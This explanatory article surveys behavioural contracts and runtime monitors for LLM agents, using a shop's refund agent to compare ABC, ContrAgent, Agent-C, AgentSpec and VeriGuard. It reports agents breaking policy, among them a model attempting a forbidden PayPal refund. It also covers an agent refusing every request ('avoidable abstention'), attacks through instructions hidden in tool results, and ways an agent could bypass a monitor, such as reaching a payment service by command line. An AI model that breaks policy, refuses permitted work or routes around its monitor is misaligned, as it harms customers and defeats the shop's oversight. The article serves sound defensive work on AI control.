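# Behavioural contracts for autonomous AI agents: runtime enforcement and probabilistic guarantees of compliance

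## What is a behavioural contract for an agent?

A behavioural contract for an AI agent is a machine-checkable statement of what must hold before and during the agent's work, and what happens after a violation. A separate program, the monitor, compares the agent's steps with the contract while the agent runs. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have long written contracts for code, and from industries such as car and aircraft making, where engineers write them for components supplied by different firms. In 2026 several groups applied it to agents built on large language models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out one of the broadest of these proposals, a framework called ABC.

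### Agents, sessions and traces

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools and writing messages. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as a database query or a payment. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' plans and actions, lists four ingredients: the model, its tools, the state of the environment the tools act on, and a set of specifications that define correct behaviour. A session is one complete run of the agent on a task, and T is the number of steps in it. A session's trace is the recorded sequence of its states and actions.

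Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests in sessions of T = 20 steps. In each step, the agent can look up an order, ask a member of staff for approval, pay a refund, or reply to the customer. The shop has three rules. The agent must not pay a refund before looking up the order, and it must not pay more than 200 euros without human approval. It should also state the order number in every reply, which matters less than the other two rules but saves the customer service desk a lot of searching.

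A rule can be checked only against what the trace records. In ABC, a trace alternates states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, up to the final state s_T. The state covers the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's working memory and whatever the software can observe of the environment. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a simpler trace for their system ContrAgent. Each agent action has one position, and the result of a tool call is recorded at the same position as the call. They concentrate on tool calls because a model's reasoning has effects outside the conversation only through the calls it issues. That focus suits the shop's two money rules, but the rule about order numbers concerns text, so the trace must also contain the replies.

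### What a prompt lacks

The shop could put its three rules into the prompt, the text that instructs the model. Bhardwaj objects that prompts have no formal semantics, meaning that no procedure takes a prompt and a trace and returns "kept" or "broken". An instruction like "be careful with large refunds" can't be checked this way because nobody has defined "large". The rule about 200 euros is clear enough to test with a few lines of code, but no such code runs if the rule is only in the prompt.

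*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how programs use language models, uses a scale to separate these cases. Developers state a "prompt-only" constraint to the model and never verify it. With a "code-checked" constraint, the program tests each value and rejects or repairs any that fails. A "capability-bound" constraint is one the model has no means of violating, for instance because the developers never gave it the tool it would need. The 200-euro rule can be prompt-only or code-checked with the same wording.

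Rules given only in the prompt do influence models, but how strongly depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues measured this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written operating procedures. They looked at tasks where the right behaviour was to hold back from a forbidden action. With the procedure in the prompt, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 94% on these tasks, while one running on the smaller Flash-Lite averaged 45%. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose much of its agent's compliance, even if it keeps the same prompt.

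### Contracts in software and engineering

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if condition P is true before program Q starts, condition R will be true when it finishes. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) turned this line of work into a method for everyday programming, using a Paris courier service as the model. The client must pay 100 francs and hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and has no dimension above 2 metres. The courier must deliver it within four hours. In software, the client is the code that makes a call, and it must meet a precondition, which has to be true when the call begins. The courier is the routine that answers the call, and it must meet a postcondition, which has to be true when the routine returns. Meyer adds the class invariant, a consistency condition on a whole object. It must be true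 once the object exists, and every routine that outside code can call must leave it true, although it may be temporarily false while a routine is running.

A courier who agrees to deliver parcels up to a certain weight has no obligation to deliver a heavier one. Similarly, Meyer writes that a routine "is not bound to do anything" when the caller breaks the precondition. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

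Meyer treats every contract violation as a bug, not as a special case that the program should expect. This makes sense when a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it permanently. But a language model samples its output, so it may break a rule once in two hundred sessions even though no line of code is faulty. Much of what agent contracts add to Meyer's scheme is meant to handle these occasional violations.

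Engineers of embedded systems had meanwhile extended contracts from single calls to components that run continuously. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) describes the expected behaviour of a component by pairs of an assumption and a promise, and Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, gathered the theory into a monograph. The assumption A is the set of behaviours that the component may count on from its surroundings. The guarantee G is the set of behaviours that the component owes in return. Xiao and colleagues restate the condition for a component M to satisfy its contract:

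`behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ (complement of A)`

Every run of the component must either keep the guarantee or fall outside the assumption. In an example close to the refund agent, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service breaks down and reports a limit of 10,000 euros, an agent that pays out 9,000 has still kept its contract. The shop has lost the money, but the fault lies with the service.

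A broken assumption releases the agent from its guarantee, so whoever writes the contract can make compliance easier by assuming more. If the assumption can never be true, every agent satisfies the contract, which is why, in the theory, a contract is "compatible" only if at least one environment can satisfy its assumption. This requirement is so weak that even a contract that assumes customers never lie would meet it.

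When ContrAgent scores a finished trace, it checks the assumption over the whole session and does not count violations against the agent if the assumption failed. A forbidden refund at step 5 is therefore not counted if the policy service goes down at step 15. As a result, violation counts from recorded traces can be too low when the agent's environment is unreliable. This problem does not arise at runtime, because the assumption still holds at step 5 and the monitor rejects the refund.

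### The six parts of an ABC contract

Bhardwaj defines a contract as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

`C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)`

All but the last are sets of predicates, meaning tests that come out true or false.

- P holds the preconditions, which are tests on the initial state s₀.
- I_hard holds the hard invariants, tests on states that must come out true at every step. Bhardwaj's example is that no personally identifiable information leaves the system. One failure breaches the contract.
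- I_soft holds the soft invariants, tests on states that may fail for a while if compliance returns within a set number of steps k. A professional tone is the standard example.
- G_hard holds the hard rules on actions, such as spending limits and forbidden tools. Every single action must pass them.
- G_soft holds soft rules on actions, for example a warning threshold for response time.
- R is the recovery map. It takes a broken soft rule and the current state and returns a short sequence of corrective actions. It may have no entry for some combinations, and then the monitor reports a failed recovery and leaves the matter to a human or to the program that coordinates the agents.

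G stands for "governance", which here means limits on an agent's actions. Hard rules have no entry in the recovery map.

Bhardwaj links the two kinds of rule to an old distinction in the theory of programs. Hard rules are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Soft rules are a bounded form of liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens. The monitor can report a failure as soon as k steps pass without a repair, because no later event can undo it. Without this deadline, the monitor would have to wait until the end of the session.

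The ABC tuple has no equivalent of Meyer's postcondition. It has tests for the start of a session and for every step, but no part that states what the agent must have achieved by the end. A refund agent that politely refuses every request and includes the order number satisfies all of the shop's rules. One could try to write the required result as an invariant, though invariants are an odd place for it. The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), repeats the tuple unchanged, with no place for a postcondition, but its conditions for chaining agents require one agent's postcondition to supply the next agent's preconditions.

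Preconditions in ABC are also narrower than assumptions in the engineering tradition, because they concern only the initial state s₀. If the order database goes down at step 9, the agent is still bound by its obligations under the contract.

Bhardwaj's first definition of satisfying a contract, the deterministic one, has two further oddities. It requires the preconditions to be true for an agent to comply, so an agent that starts work in a forbidden state fails its contract, whereas Meyer's routine would have no obligations in that case. It also requires every invariant and action rule, including the soft ones, to hold throughout, and then adds a clause about repairing soft violations. That clause can never apply, because a single soft violation already makes the agent non-compliant. These oddities may not matter much, since Bhardwaj presents the definition as a baseline that is too strict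 for language models. The probabilistic definition that replaces it improves on both points by considering only sessions whose preconditions hold and requiring unbroken compliance only with hard rules.

### The refund agent's contract

Writing the shop's rules as an ABC contract requires the software around the agent to keep four facts in the state: the order number in the customer's request (`order`), the set of orders the agent has successfully looked up (`looked_up`), the refunds a member of staff has approved (`approved`), and the text of the latest reply (`last_reply`). The full contract looks like this.

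| Part | Rule in words | Test |
|---|---|---|
| P | The customer has logged in and the request names an order | `customer` and `order` both have a value in s₀ |
| G_hard | No refund before the agent has looked up the order | if the action is `refund(o, x)`, then `o` is in `looked_up` |
| G_hard | No refund above 200 euros without human approval | if the action is `refund(o, x)` and x > 200, then `(o, x)` is in `approved` |
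| I_soft | Every reply states the order number | `last_reply` is empty or contains `order` |
| R | If a reply lacks the order number, prompt the model again for a reply that has it | compliance must return within k = 2 steps |
| I_hard, G_soft | none | none |

The table lists the lookup rule as a rule about an action, but the action alone doesn't show whether the agent complied, because `refund(4711, 120)` reads the same whether or not a lookup came first. Under Bhardwaj's definition, action rules test only actions, which would exclude the lookup rule. The formulas for scoring compliance, however, apply every test to a state and an action together, and the contract relies on that reading. Bhardwaj and colleagues add in the sequel that the evaluator is stateless, so that it can judge any turn without the turns before it. The state must therefore already contain the history, which is recorded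 in `looked_up`. The shop could also phrase the rule as an invariant on states, "no order has received a refund without a lookup". That test turns false only after the money has been sent, so it is adequate for an audit but can't prevent the refund.

The order-number rule went the other way, from actions to states, because a test on actions can count a violation as repaired when it isn't. Suppose the test were "if this action is a reply, it contains the order number", and the agent sends a reply without the number and then makes a tool call. The tool call is not a reply, so the test passes and the violation counts as repaired, although the customer never received the number. With the test on `last_reply`, the violation stands until the agent sends a reply that contains the number.

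Here are two sessions under this contract. In the left-hand one the customer wants 260 euros back, and in the right-hand one 120.

| Step | Compliant session | Session with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `lookup(4711)`: order found, 260 euros | `lookup(4711)`: the database times out |
| 1 | reply: order 4711 needs approval | reply: order 4711 is under review |
| 2 | `ask_approval(4711, 260)`: staff approve | `refund(4711, 120)`: money paid |
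| 3 | `refund(4711, 260)`: money paid | `lookup(4711)`: order found, 120 euros |
| 4 | reply without an order number | reply: refund for order 4711 is on its way |
| 5 | corrected reply with the number 4711 | reply with the number 4711 |
| 6–19 | further replies, all with the number | further replies, all with the number |

In the compliant session, the refund at step 3 passes both hard tests because step 0 added the order to `looked_up` and step 2 added the payment to `approved`. The reply at step 4 breaks the soft rule, but the correction follows one step later, within the two-step window, so the session still complies.

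The other session breaches its contract at step 2. The payment is below 200 euros, so it needs no approval, but no lookup had succeeded at that point. A monitor with the power to block actions would have stopped it. The later lookup at step 3, the sixteen faultless replies and the fact that the customer turned out to be entitled to the 120 euros do not undo the breach, because these rules are about procedure.

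A session can also satisfy the contract but have an outcome the shop would never have wanted. Suppose the agent looks up order 4711 and then pays two refunds of 150 euros each. Both payments pass both hard tests, so the shop pays out 300 euros without anyone's approval. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that its mechanism enforces a contract against any agent, even a malicious one, but concedes that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". The hard part is noticing the mistake, which in this case is then easy to fix by keeping a running total of refunds for each order and comparing it with 200 euros.

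### Other ways to write a contract

ContrAgent has no separate lists for states and actions. A contract in that system is a pair of formulas, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee, over a fixed vocabulary of tests such as "the agent calls tool X" or "the amount in this call is at most 42". Time enters through the operators of temporal logic. Xiao and colleagues write the rule "refund only after a policy check" as follows, with the tool names spelled out:

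`(¬Call(refund) U Call(check_policy)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund)`

U means "until" and G means "always", so the formula requires that the agent either makes no refund call until it has called the policy check, or never makes a refund call at all. The second half is needed because "until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually. Without the second half, a session in which the customer only asked about opening hours would count as a violation because the agent never called the policy check.

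Software can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one action at a time and stores just enough history to give a verdict. Xiao and colleagues built a short violating trace for each of four rules, including this one, in which every call was legitimate by itself. The traces were designed so that a guard checking one call at a time would miss all four violations, and it did. The automata caught all four. ABC's evaluator also checks one turn at a time, but it can catch the same violations if the state holds the right history. In ContrAgent, the formula determines what history to track, while under ABC somebody has to maintain a list like `looked_up` and can get it wrong.

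The formula has two weaknesses of its own. First, `Call` records that the agent called a tool, not that the tool answered, so the breached session from the table would pass if `lookup` replaced `check_policy`. Whoever writes the contract has to add a test on the result, which the vocabulary includes. Second, the formula doesn't require the lookup and the refund to be for the same order. *Soteria* uses variables to require that every cancellation of a reservation x come after a lookup of the same x. ContrAgent can compare a field of a call with a stored value, which should be enough for an agent that deals with one order per session.

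All of ContrAgent's tests are deterministic, so the same trace always gets the same verdict, but they can check for "professional tone" only by searching for certain words. ABC allows any predicate, and Bhardwaj's experiments with live agents used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check whether each rule held.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes contracts from the perspective of the business that has to maintain the agent. Its contracts have five parts, (C, I, A, V, G), and the letters have different meanings than in ABC. C is the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs. I is the input, the request that starts the agent. A is the set of acceptable outcomes. V is the procedure that grades a session, partly with code and partly with a language model. G is an operating envelope of limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost, together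 with absolute prohibitions.

The ABC tuple has no equivalent of the set A, which for the shop might contain a justified refund, a refusal with a reason, and a handover to a human when information is missing. An agent that refuses everybody then fails, a fault Song calls "avoidable abstention". The format also distinguishes between lookups that return a value, succeed but find nothing, fail, or return stale data. If a required item did not come back with a value, the agent may only hold off or escalate, and must name what is missing. In the breached session, this rule would have ruled out the refund after the time-out at step 0, without a clause written for that case. Besides pass and fail, grading has a third verdict, "Indeterminate", for cases in which the grader reached no conclusion, and safety rules count it as a failure.

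Song writes contracts as structured text files in which each rule has a permanent identifier, so that a test or log entry citing R03 still refers to the right rule years later. This is a proposal for good practice more than a tested result. Song offers no proofs or benchmark and states that neither of the two case studies is a controlled experiment. Song regards ABC's enforcement software as one possible way to put the contracts into effect.

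*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) responds to a different accident, in which two agents in a research system fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran undetected for eleven days and cost 47,000 dollars. The paper's contract has seven parts: the input, the output, the agent's skills, its resource budgets, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for termination. The budgets are the core. A contract might allow 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services and 5 dollars of external cost. The contract starts as a draft, becomes active, and ends in exactly one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. The definitions conflict when consumption equals the budget, because an agent that makes exactly 50 of its 50 calls both satisfies the constraint and triggers the violation.

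Such a contract limits the resources an agent uses but leaves its conduct mostly unrestricted. The list of skills can withhold the refund tool from an agent, but it does not specify when an agent that has the tool may use it. With only budgets in place, the refund agent could pay 5,000 euros to a stranger without nearing its token limit. Bhardwaj regards the two kinds of contract as complementary. The shop could use Ye and Tan's budgets to stop an endless conversation, and the lookup and approval rules to govern what the agent does in a short one.

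## What can be enforced while the agent runs?

A monitor between an agent and its tools can block every forbidden call if a few conditions hold. It is much less able to make the agent take required actions, because blocking a wrong action does not produce the right one.

### One refund on its way through the monitor

Suppose a customer wants 260 euros back for order 4711. The refund agent has looked up the order, but it proposes `refund(4711, 260)` without asking staff for approval. The call is still only text from the model. The software around the agent parses this text into a tool name and arguments and passes them to the monitor before it runs the payment tool. In the monitor's state, `looked_up` contains 4711 and `approved` is empty. The monitor applies the contract's tests to the state and the call. The lookup rule passes and the approval rule fails, so the verdict is a violation. If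 both had passed, the payment tool would have run.

The simplest response to a violation is to block the call. ContrAgent does this by default, though whoever writes the contract can instead redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a human. Xiao and colleagues also have the monitor send the model a short message that names the violated contract and, where possible, the missing step, in this case asking for approval. The monitor then deletes the rejected call from its own trace, so that a running total of refunds for order 4711 doesn't include 260 euros that the shop never paid.

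In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger (such as an upcoming refund), a set of checks, and one or more of four responses. The software can stop the task, run a predefined action, ask the user to inspect the call, or tell the language model to examine its own plan and propose something else. The last response returns the decision to the model that made the mistake, so the new proposal also needs to be checked.

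Rewriting a call is risky. A monitor could cut the refund to 200 euros, which would satisfy the approval rule but leave the customer 60 euros short. Rewriting makes sense where only one correction is possible, such as adding a missing order number to a reply.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, a framework that places a "review" verdict between permit and deny for actions that need a human decision. AgentBound checks each action against the agent's permissions, the owner's rules of conduct, and the target site's description of what the action does, then applies the strictest resulting verdict. A refund within the agent's spending limit may therefore still need a manager's approval, but that approval can't authorize a refund above the limit.

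### Where a monitor can intercept the call

In the sequel to ABC, Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three places where software can intercept the refund call. One is inside the agent framework, the program that runs the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls. A hook there receives the parsed call, the agent's identity and the framework's internal state. This position provides the most information, but each framework needs its own adapter. AgentSpec works this way in the LangChain framework, with hooks before an action, after its result and at the end of the task.

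A monitor can also sit on the tool protocol, the connection through which the agent's software sends calls to a tool server. It receives only tool calls and their results, as structured messages, whichever framework the agent runs on. It therefore can't apply the order-number rule to replies that the refund agent writes as ordinary text.

The remaining place for enforcement is the network path to the company that hosts the model. A proxy there handles raw requests and responses and has to reconstruct the refund call from them. When several agents share one process, the proxy needs extra information to identify which one made the call.

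For a refund, it matters most whether the monitor acts before the payment tool runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues call blocking the tool at that point pre-action denial. Post-action denial lets the tool run but withholds the result from the agent. This is useful if, for example, a lookup returns another customer's address, because withholding the result keeps the address out of the conversation. After a refund, however, the money has gone, and an agent that never gets the receipt may well try to pay again.

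Some frameworks can't block a call before it runs, so AgentAssert, the open-source library that implements ABC, includes a table of the places where it can't enforce anything. If a framework can only deny an action after it has happened, turning on "enforcement" records irreversible mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

The monitor can also fail. The contract file may be malformed, the evaluator may crash, or the server that stores the rules may be unreachable. A monitor that fails closed then denies the action, and one that fails open permits it. The shop would presumably want refunds to fail closed, since making a customer wait an hour is a smaller problem than making an unchecked payment. It could let answers about opening hours fail open.

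Whichever policy applies, the log needs a third entry besides "complied" and "violated" for calls on which the monitor reached no verdict, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call "unevaluated". Suppose that out of 100 refund calls, 90 pass, 4 fail and 6 remain unevaluated. The compliance rate is 96% if the six count as passes and 90% if they count as failures. AgentAssert leaves them out of the denominator, which gives 90 out of 94, or 95.7%. This estimate is fair only if evaluator errors are equally common among compliant and violating calls. If unusual requests both crash the evaluator and make the agent more likely to commit violations, 95.7% is too high.

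### Why halting is not enough for every rule

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a program that watches another program's steps and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties, the rules that forbid something bad from ever happening. Basin (2012) summarises the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether the rule holds, and no initial part of a compliant sequence may violate the rule.

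The second condition follows because halting the agent makes the steps up to that point the whole session. If the monitor stops the refund agent just before an unapproved payment, the shortened session contains no unapproved payment, so it complies. A different rule might require that a confirmation email eventually follow every refund. Between the refund and the email, the session doesn't comply yet but still can. Halting at that point makes the breach permanent, but if the monitor keeps waiting, the email may never come.

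In the theory, an edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress single actions and insert its own, as well as halt the agent, and it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The shop's monitor could send a standard confirmation after each refund. It could also hold the refund until the agent has written the confirmation and then release both, but this works only if the agent will write the email before the payment tool has answered. Somebody must prepare any inserted action in advance, which is easy for a confirmation but hard for an apology that fits the customer's complaint. Time limits are a separate difficulty because a monitor can measure time but can't stop it from passing.

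ABC's soft rules fall on the wrong side of Schneider's line, even though they have a deadline. ABC measures soft compliance at step t as the share of soft rules that hold, C_soft(t), and tolerates a shortfall of δ. The condition for repair within k steps is:

`whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) has C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ`

The deadline lets a program check this on a finite trace. The refund agent has one soft rule, so its score is always 0 or 1. If the reply at step 4 lacks the order number, the score must be back at 1 by step 6.

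Halting doesn't help here. Suppose the agent's next draft, at step 5, also lacks the number, and the monitor ends the session instead of sending it. If the early stop counts as the end of the session, T is now 4 and the repair window ends there too. The score at step 4 is 0, so the session has definitely broken the condition. If the session had continued, a repair at step 6 could still have met the condition.

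So something has to produce a correct reply. The monitor can supply a missing order number itself by adding "Order 4711" to the text. To correct the tone, it has to prompt the model again, and whether the second attempt is better depends on the model. According to Bhardwaj, recovery succeeded in 17% to 100% of cases across the models in ABC's trials. The monitor could also hold back every reply that breaks the rule, but that would in effect turn the soft rule into a hard one, and a customer whose agent never gets the tone right would receive no answer.

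ContrAgent has the same limit when a contract requires a follow-up action. If the contract requires a particular tool call as the next action, the monitor notifies the agent and rejects every other proposal, but the duty remains unmet if the session ends without that call. For duties without a deadline, the monitor sends a final reminder at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent ignores it.

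In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the limits of enforcement in their theorems. Their system, Agent-C, can express rules about the past ("authenticate before reading an order") and about the future ("close every file you open"). For each proposed call, it translates the rules, the trace so far and the call into one logical formula. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for ways to make such formulas true, and allows the call only if some continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules.

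Kamath and colleagues prove that the calls Agent-C allows always leave such a continuation available, but the model may not follow it. Their theorem about whole sessions therefore covers only sessions that Agent-C can close in a state it labels safe. For example, if the agent stops with a file still open, the session ends in an error state and the theorem doesn't cover it.

### When blocking needs no probability

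For a rule that forbids certain calls, such as the approval rule, a monitor can offer certainty if three conditions hold:

- Every route to the tool passes through the monitor, which can deny the call before it runs.
- The monitor evaluates the rule correctly, on data that are true when the tool runs.
- Any error in the monitor leads to a denial.

The agent then can't make an unapproved payment above 200 euros in any session, whichever model it uses and however a customer manipulates it. The probability p of keeping this rule is exactly 1, and the shop needs no test sessions to establish that. The guarantee covers only calls that run, so the agent may still propose forbidden refunds.

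The first condition, that every consequential action passes the checkpoint before it reaches an outside system, depends on how the system is set up. Kaul and colleagues explicitly assume it in AgentBound. An agent that also has a command line might reach the payment service without using the `refund` tool. The shop can prevent this by keeping the payment service's password with the monitor, where the agent can't access it.

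One of the test cases for Agent-C illustrates the condition on data. A customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to a PayPal account, but the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and tried to make the PayPal refund anyway. The original payment method may not appear in the conversation, so Agent-C looks it up in the order database. This gives a correct verdict as long as no other program changes the database between the check and the payment, and Kamath and colleagues assume that none does. In the refund agent's case, a member of staff could withdraw an approval during that time.

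Agent-C also meets the condition on errors. Its solver has two minutes for each formula, and Agent-C discards the call unless the solver finds that a compliant continuation exists. A timeout therefore has the same effect as a violation.

A mathematical proof about the policy code does not replace these conditions. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a safety request into a Python function that allows or denies actions, together with formal conditions the function must meet. The system tests the function, and the program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that it meets them. While the agent runs, however, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. If it reads 2,600 euros as 260, the function checks the wrong amount, even if the proof succeeded. A language model also writes the formal conditions, so Miculicich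 and colleagues have the user confirm that they express what the user meant.

The same problem affects hard rules about text. Checking a rule such as "No personal information leaves the system" usually requires a classifier or a language model, and either can be wrong. A monitor can enforce the rule only as reliably as the classifier or model recognises personal information.

### How much the four systems stopped

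The table gives one main result for each of the four systems. The tests measure different things, so the results can't be used to rank the systems. All the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may break fewer rules without enforcement.

| System and test | Violations or successful attacks, without → with enforcement | Completed tasks, without → with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
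| AgentSpec, household robot | up to 79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Agent-C, retail service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| VeriGuard, agents under attack, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% → 0% | 89.0% → 85.1% |
| ContrAgent, customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% → 2% | 91% → 90% |

The zeros are less surprising given how the rules were written. In the robot test, a typical hazardous instruction is to fill a mug with water and pour it over a laptop. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of such hazards, and a single rule about what the robot may pour liquid onto stops 96 of the dangerous scenarios. A correct rule that runs before every action should prevent the hazard it describes. The result shows that the rules covered the tested hazards, but a kitchen contains other hazards that they may not cover.

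AgentSpec's test with a programming agent is more informative because the violations are harder to define. Wang and colleagues gave the agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which matches these counts without two categories where the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Human reviewers then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. In eight driving scenarios where a self-driving system had broken the law or got stuck, the hand-written rules prevented the problem every time.

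Rules written by a language model did worse. OpenAI's o1 wrote robot rules that caught 71% of the hazards and driving rules that worked in five of the eight scenarios. It turned the vague instruction not to pour liquids with unsafe results into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering the plants. But in Agent-C's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated a retail policy into rules that performed exactly as well as the hand-written ones. That policy was already precise, which probably explains much of the difference.

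Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added to each set 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93% of ordinary tasks but only 24% of adversarial ones. With Agent-C, every model complied in 100% of tasks in every set. This result follows from the theorems for rules about forbidden calls, so the test confirms that the software works as designed.

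The comparison also included AgentSpec, with rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it. It reached 84% on ordinary retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B. They note that such rules can't refer to the state of the tools, such as who owns an order.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks that try to make agents use malicious tools, for instance through instructions hidden in tool results. VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero for all four models, as did a simpler guard that gave a language model the same information and asked it whether the action was compliant. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof. The proof may matter for rarer cases, but the results on this benchmark don't show that it does.

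Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent on recorded attacks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and checked whether it would have blocked the harmful calls. For GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all 22 models, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. A contract about tool calls doesn't cover these attacks, which distracted the agent from its task or made it give the attacker's answer in its reply.

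### What enforcement costs in finished tasks

A monitor that denies everything is perfectly safe, so a safety figure means little without the share of tasks the agent still completes. Xiao and colleagues report both for 40 SOPBench tasks in each of seven domains. When a second language model judged every call, it blocked 98% of forbidden requests, the same share as ContrAgent, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones. With the rules in the prompt, the agent completed 64%. Long rule lists hurt prompting most, with success falling to 18% on tasks with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the judge.

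Agent-C raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on the retail tasks from 25.5% to 53.3%, but the measure favours Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent finished it and kept to the policy. Without enforcement, the agent complied in only 37.7% of the tasks, so its success rate could not exceed that figure. At least some of the gain is real, because the agent must have found a permitted way through many tasks in which it would otherwise have broken a rule. The figures don't show how many tasks it had finished by breaking a rule and could no longer finish under enforcement. The checks made ordinary tasks take 44% longer with this model.

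How a monitor rejects a call also affects task success. With open models, Agent-C can discard the rejected part of the model's output and sample again from there. Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call from their models. When Kamath and colleagues tried both methods on the small model Qwen3-8B, compliance was 100% either way, but retail success was 42.1% when Agent-C resampled only the rejected part and 36.5% when it requested a whole new call.

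Miculicich and colleagues compared different responses to a violation directly, using Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack.

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
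| Explain the violation and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

If the model only receives an explanation, it can still repeat the mistake, and attacks succeeded in 11.9% of cases. Blocking the action without explaining why is safe, but the agent often fails to find a way to continue. Combining the two works best for both safety and continuing the task, which supports ContrAgent's practice of sending a message with every block.

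Even a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In the healthcare domain of SOPBench, success on permitted tasks fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues traced the loss to the agent not trying again after it received the explanation, although it was free to do so.

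## What does it mean to comply with probability p?

A monitor can't enforce some rules, such as politeness, with certainty, so a contract can only guarantee that the agent follows them with some probability p. ABC's version of this guarantee, which Bhardwaj calls (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, adds two parameters, δ and k. The monitor scores every step of a session. The scores determine whether the session passes a hard condition and a soft condition, and the agent must pass each condition with probability at least p.

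### From scores to verdicts

The hard score C_hard(t) is the share of hard rules that hold at step t, just as the soft score C_soft(t) is the share of soft rules that hold. The refund agent has two hard rules, so its hard score is 0, 0.5 or 1. It has only one soft rule, so its soft score is either 0 or 1 and δ would have no effect. Suppose the shop adds three more soft rules: replies must be polite, contain at most 100 words, and be in the customer's language. In the following short session under the extended contract, the shop owes the customer 120 euros.

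| Step | Action | C_hard | C_soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `lookup(4711)`: order found, 120 euros | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | reply without the order number | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | `refund(4711, 120)`: money paid | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | reply of 140 words without the order number | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | short reply, still without the order number | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | reply that follows all four soft rules | 1 | 1 |

The soft score stays at 0.75 during the payment because the latest reply still lacks the number.

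A session passes the hard condition if the hard score is 1 at every step, as it is here. If the agent had skipped the lookup, the score at step 2 would have been 0.5, and the session would have failed, just as it would have with a score of 0. Its average hard score would still have been 0.92, so a session can have a high average despite a breach.

The soft condition allows the score to fall below 1 − δ if it returns to at least that level within k steps. With k = 2 and δ = 0.25, the session passes because the score is below the threshold of 0.75 only at step 3 and recovers at step 4. With k = 2 and δ = 0, the session fails because the score falls below the threshold of 1 at step 1 and doesn't return to 1 until step 5, after the deadline of step 3.

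An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if both of these inequalities hold:

`P[ C_hard(t) = 1 for all t from 0 to T | preconditions hold in s₀ ] ≥ p`

`P[ whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) has C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ | preconditions hold in s₀ ] ≥ p`

Compliance with probability p means that at least a share p of sessions have no hard violations, and at least a share p repair every excessive fall in the soft score in time. Bhardwaj suggests p ≥ 0.99 for safety-critical uses and thinks 0.90 may be enough for agents that only give advice. The sessions that fail one requirement can be different from those that fail the other, so an agent with p = 0.90 may keep its whole contract in only 80% of sessions.

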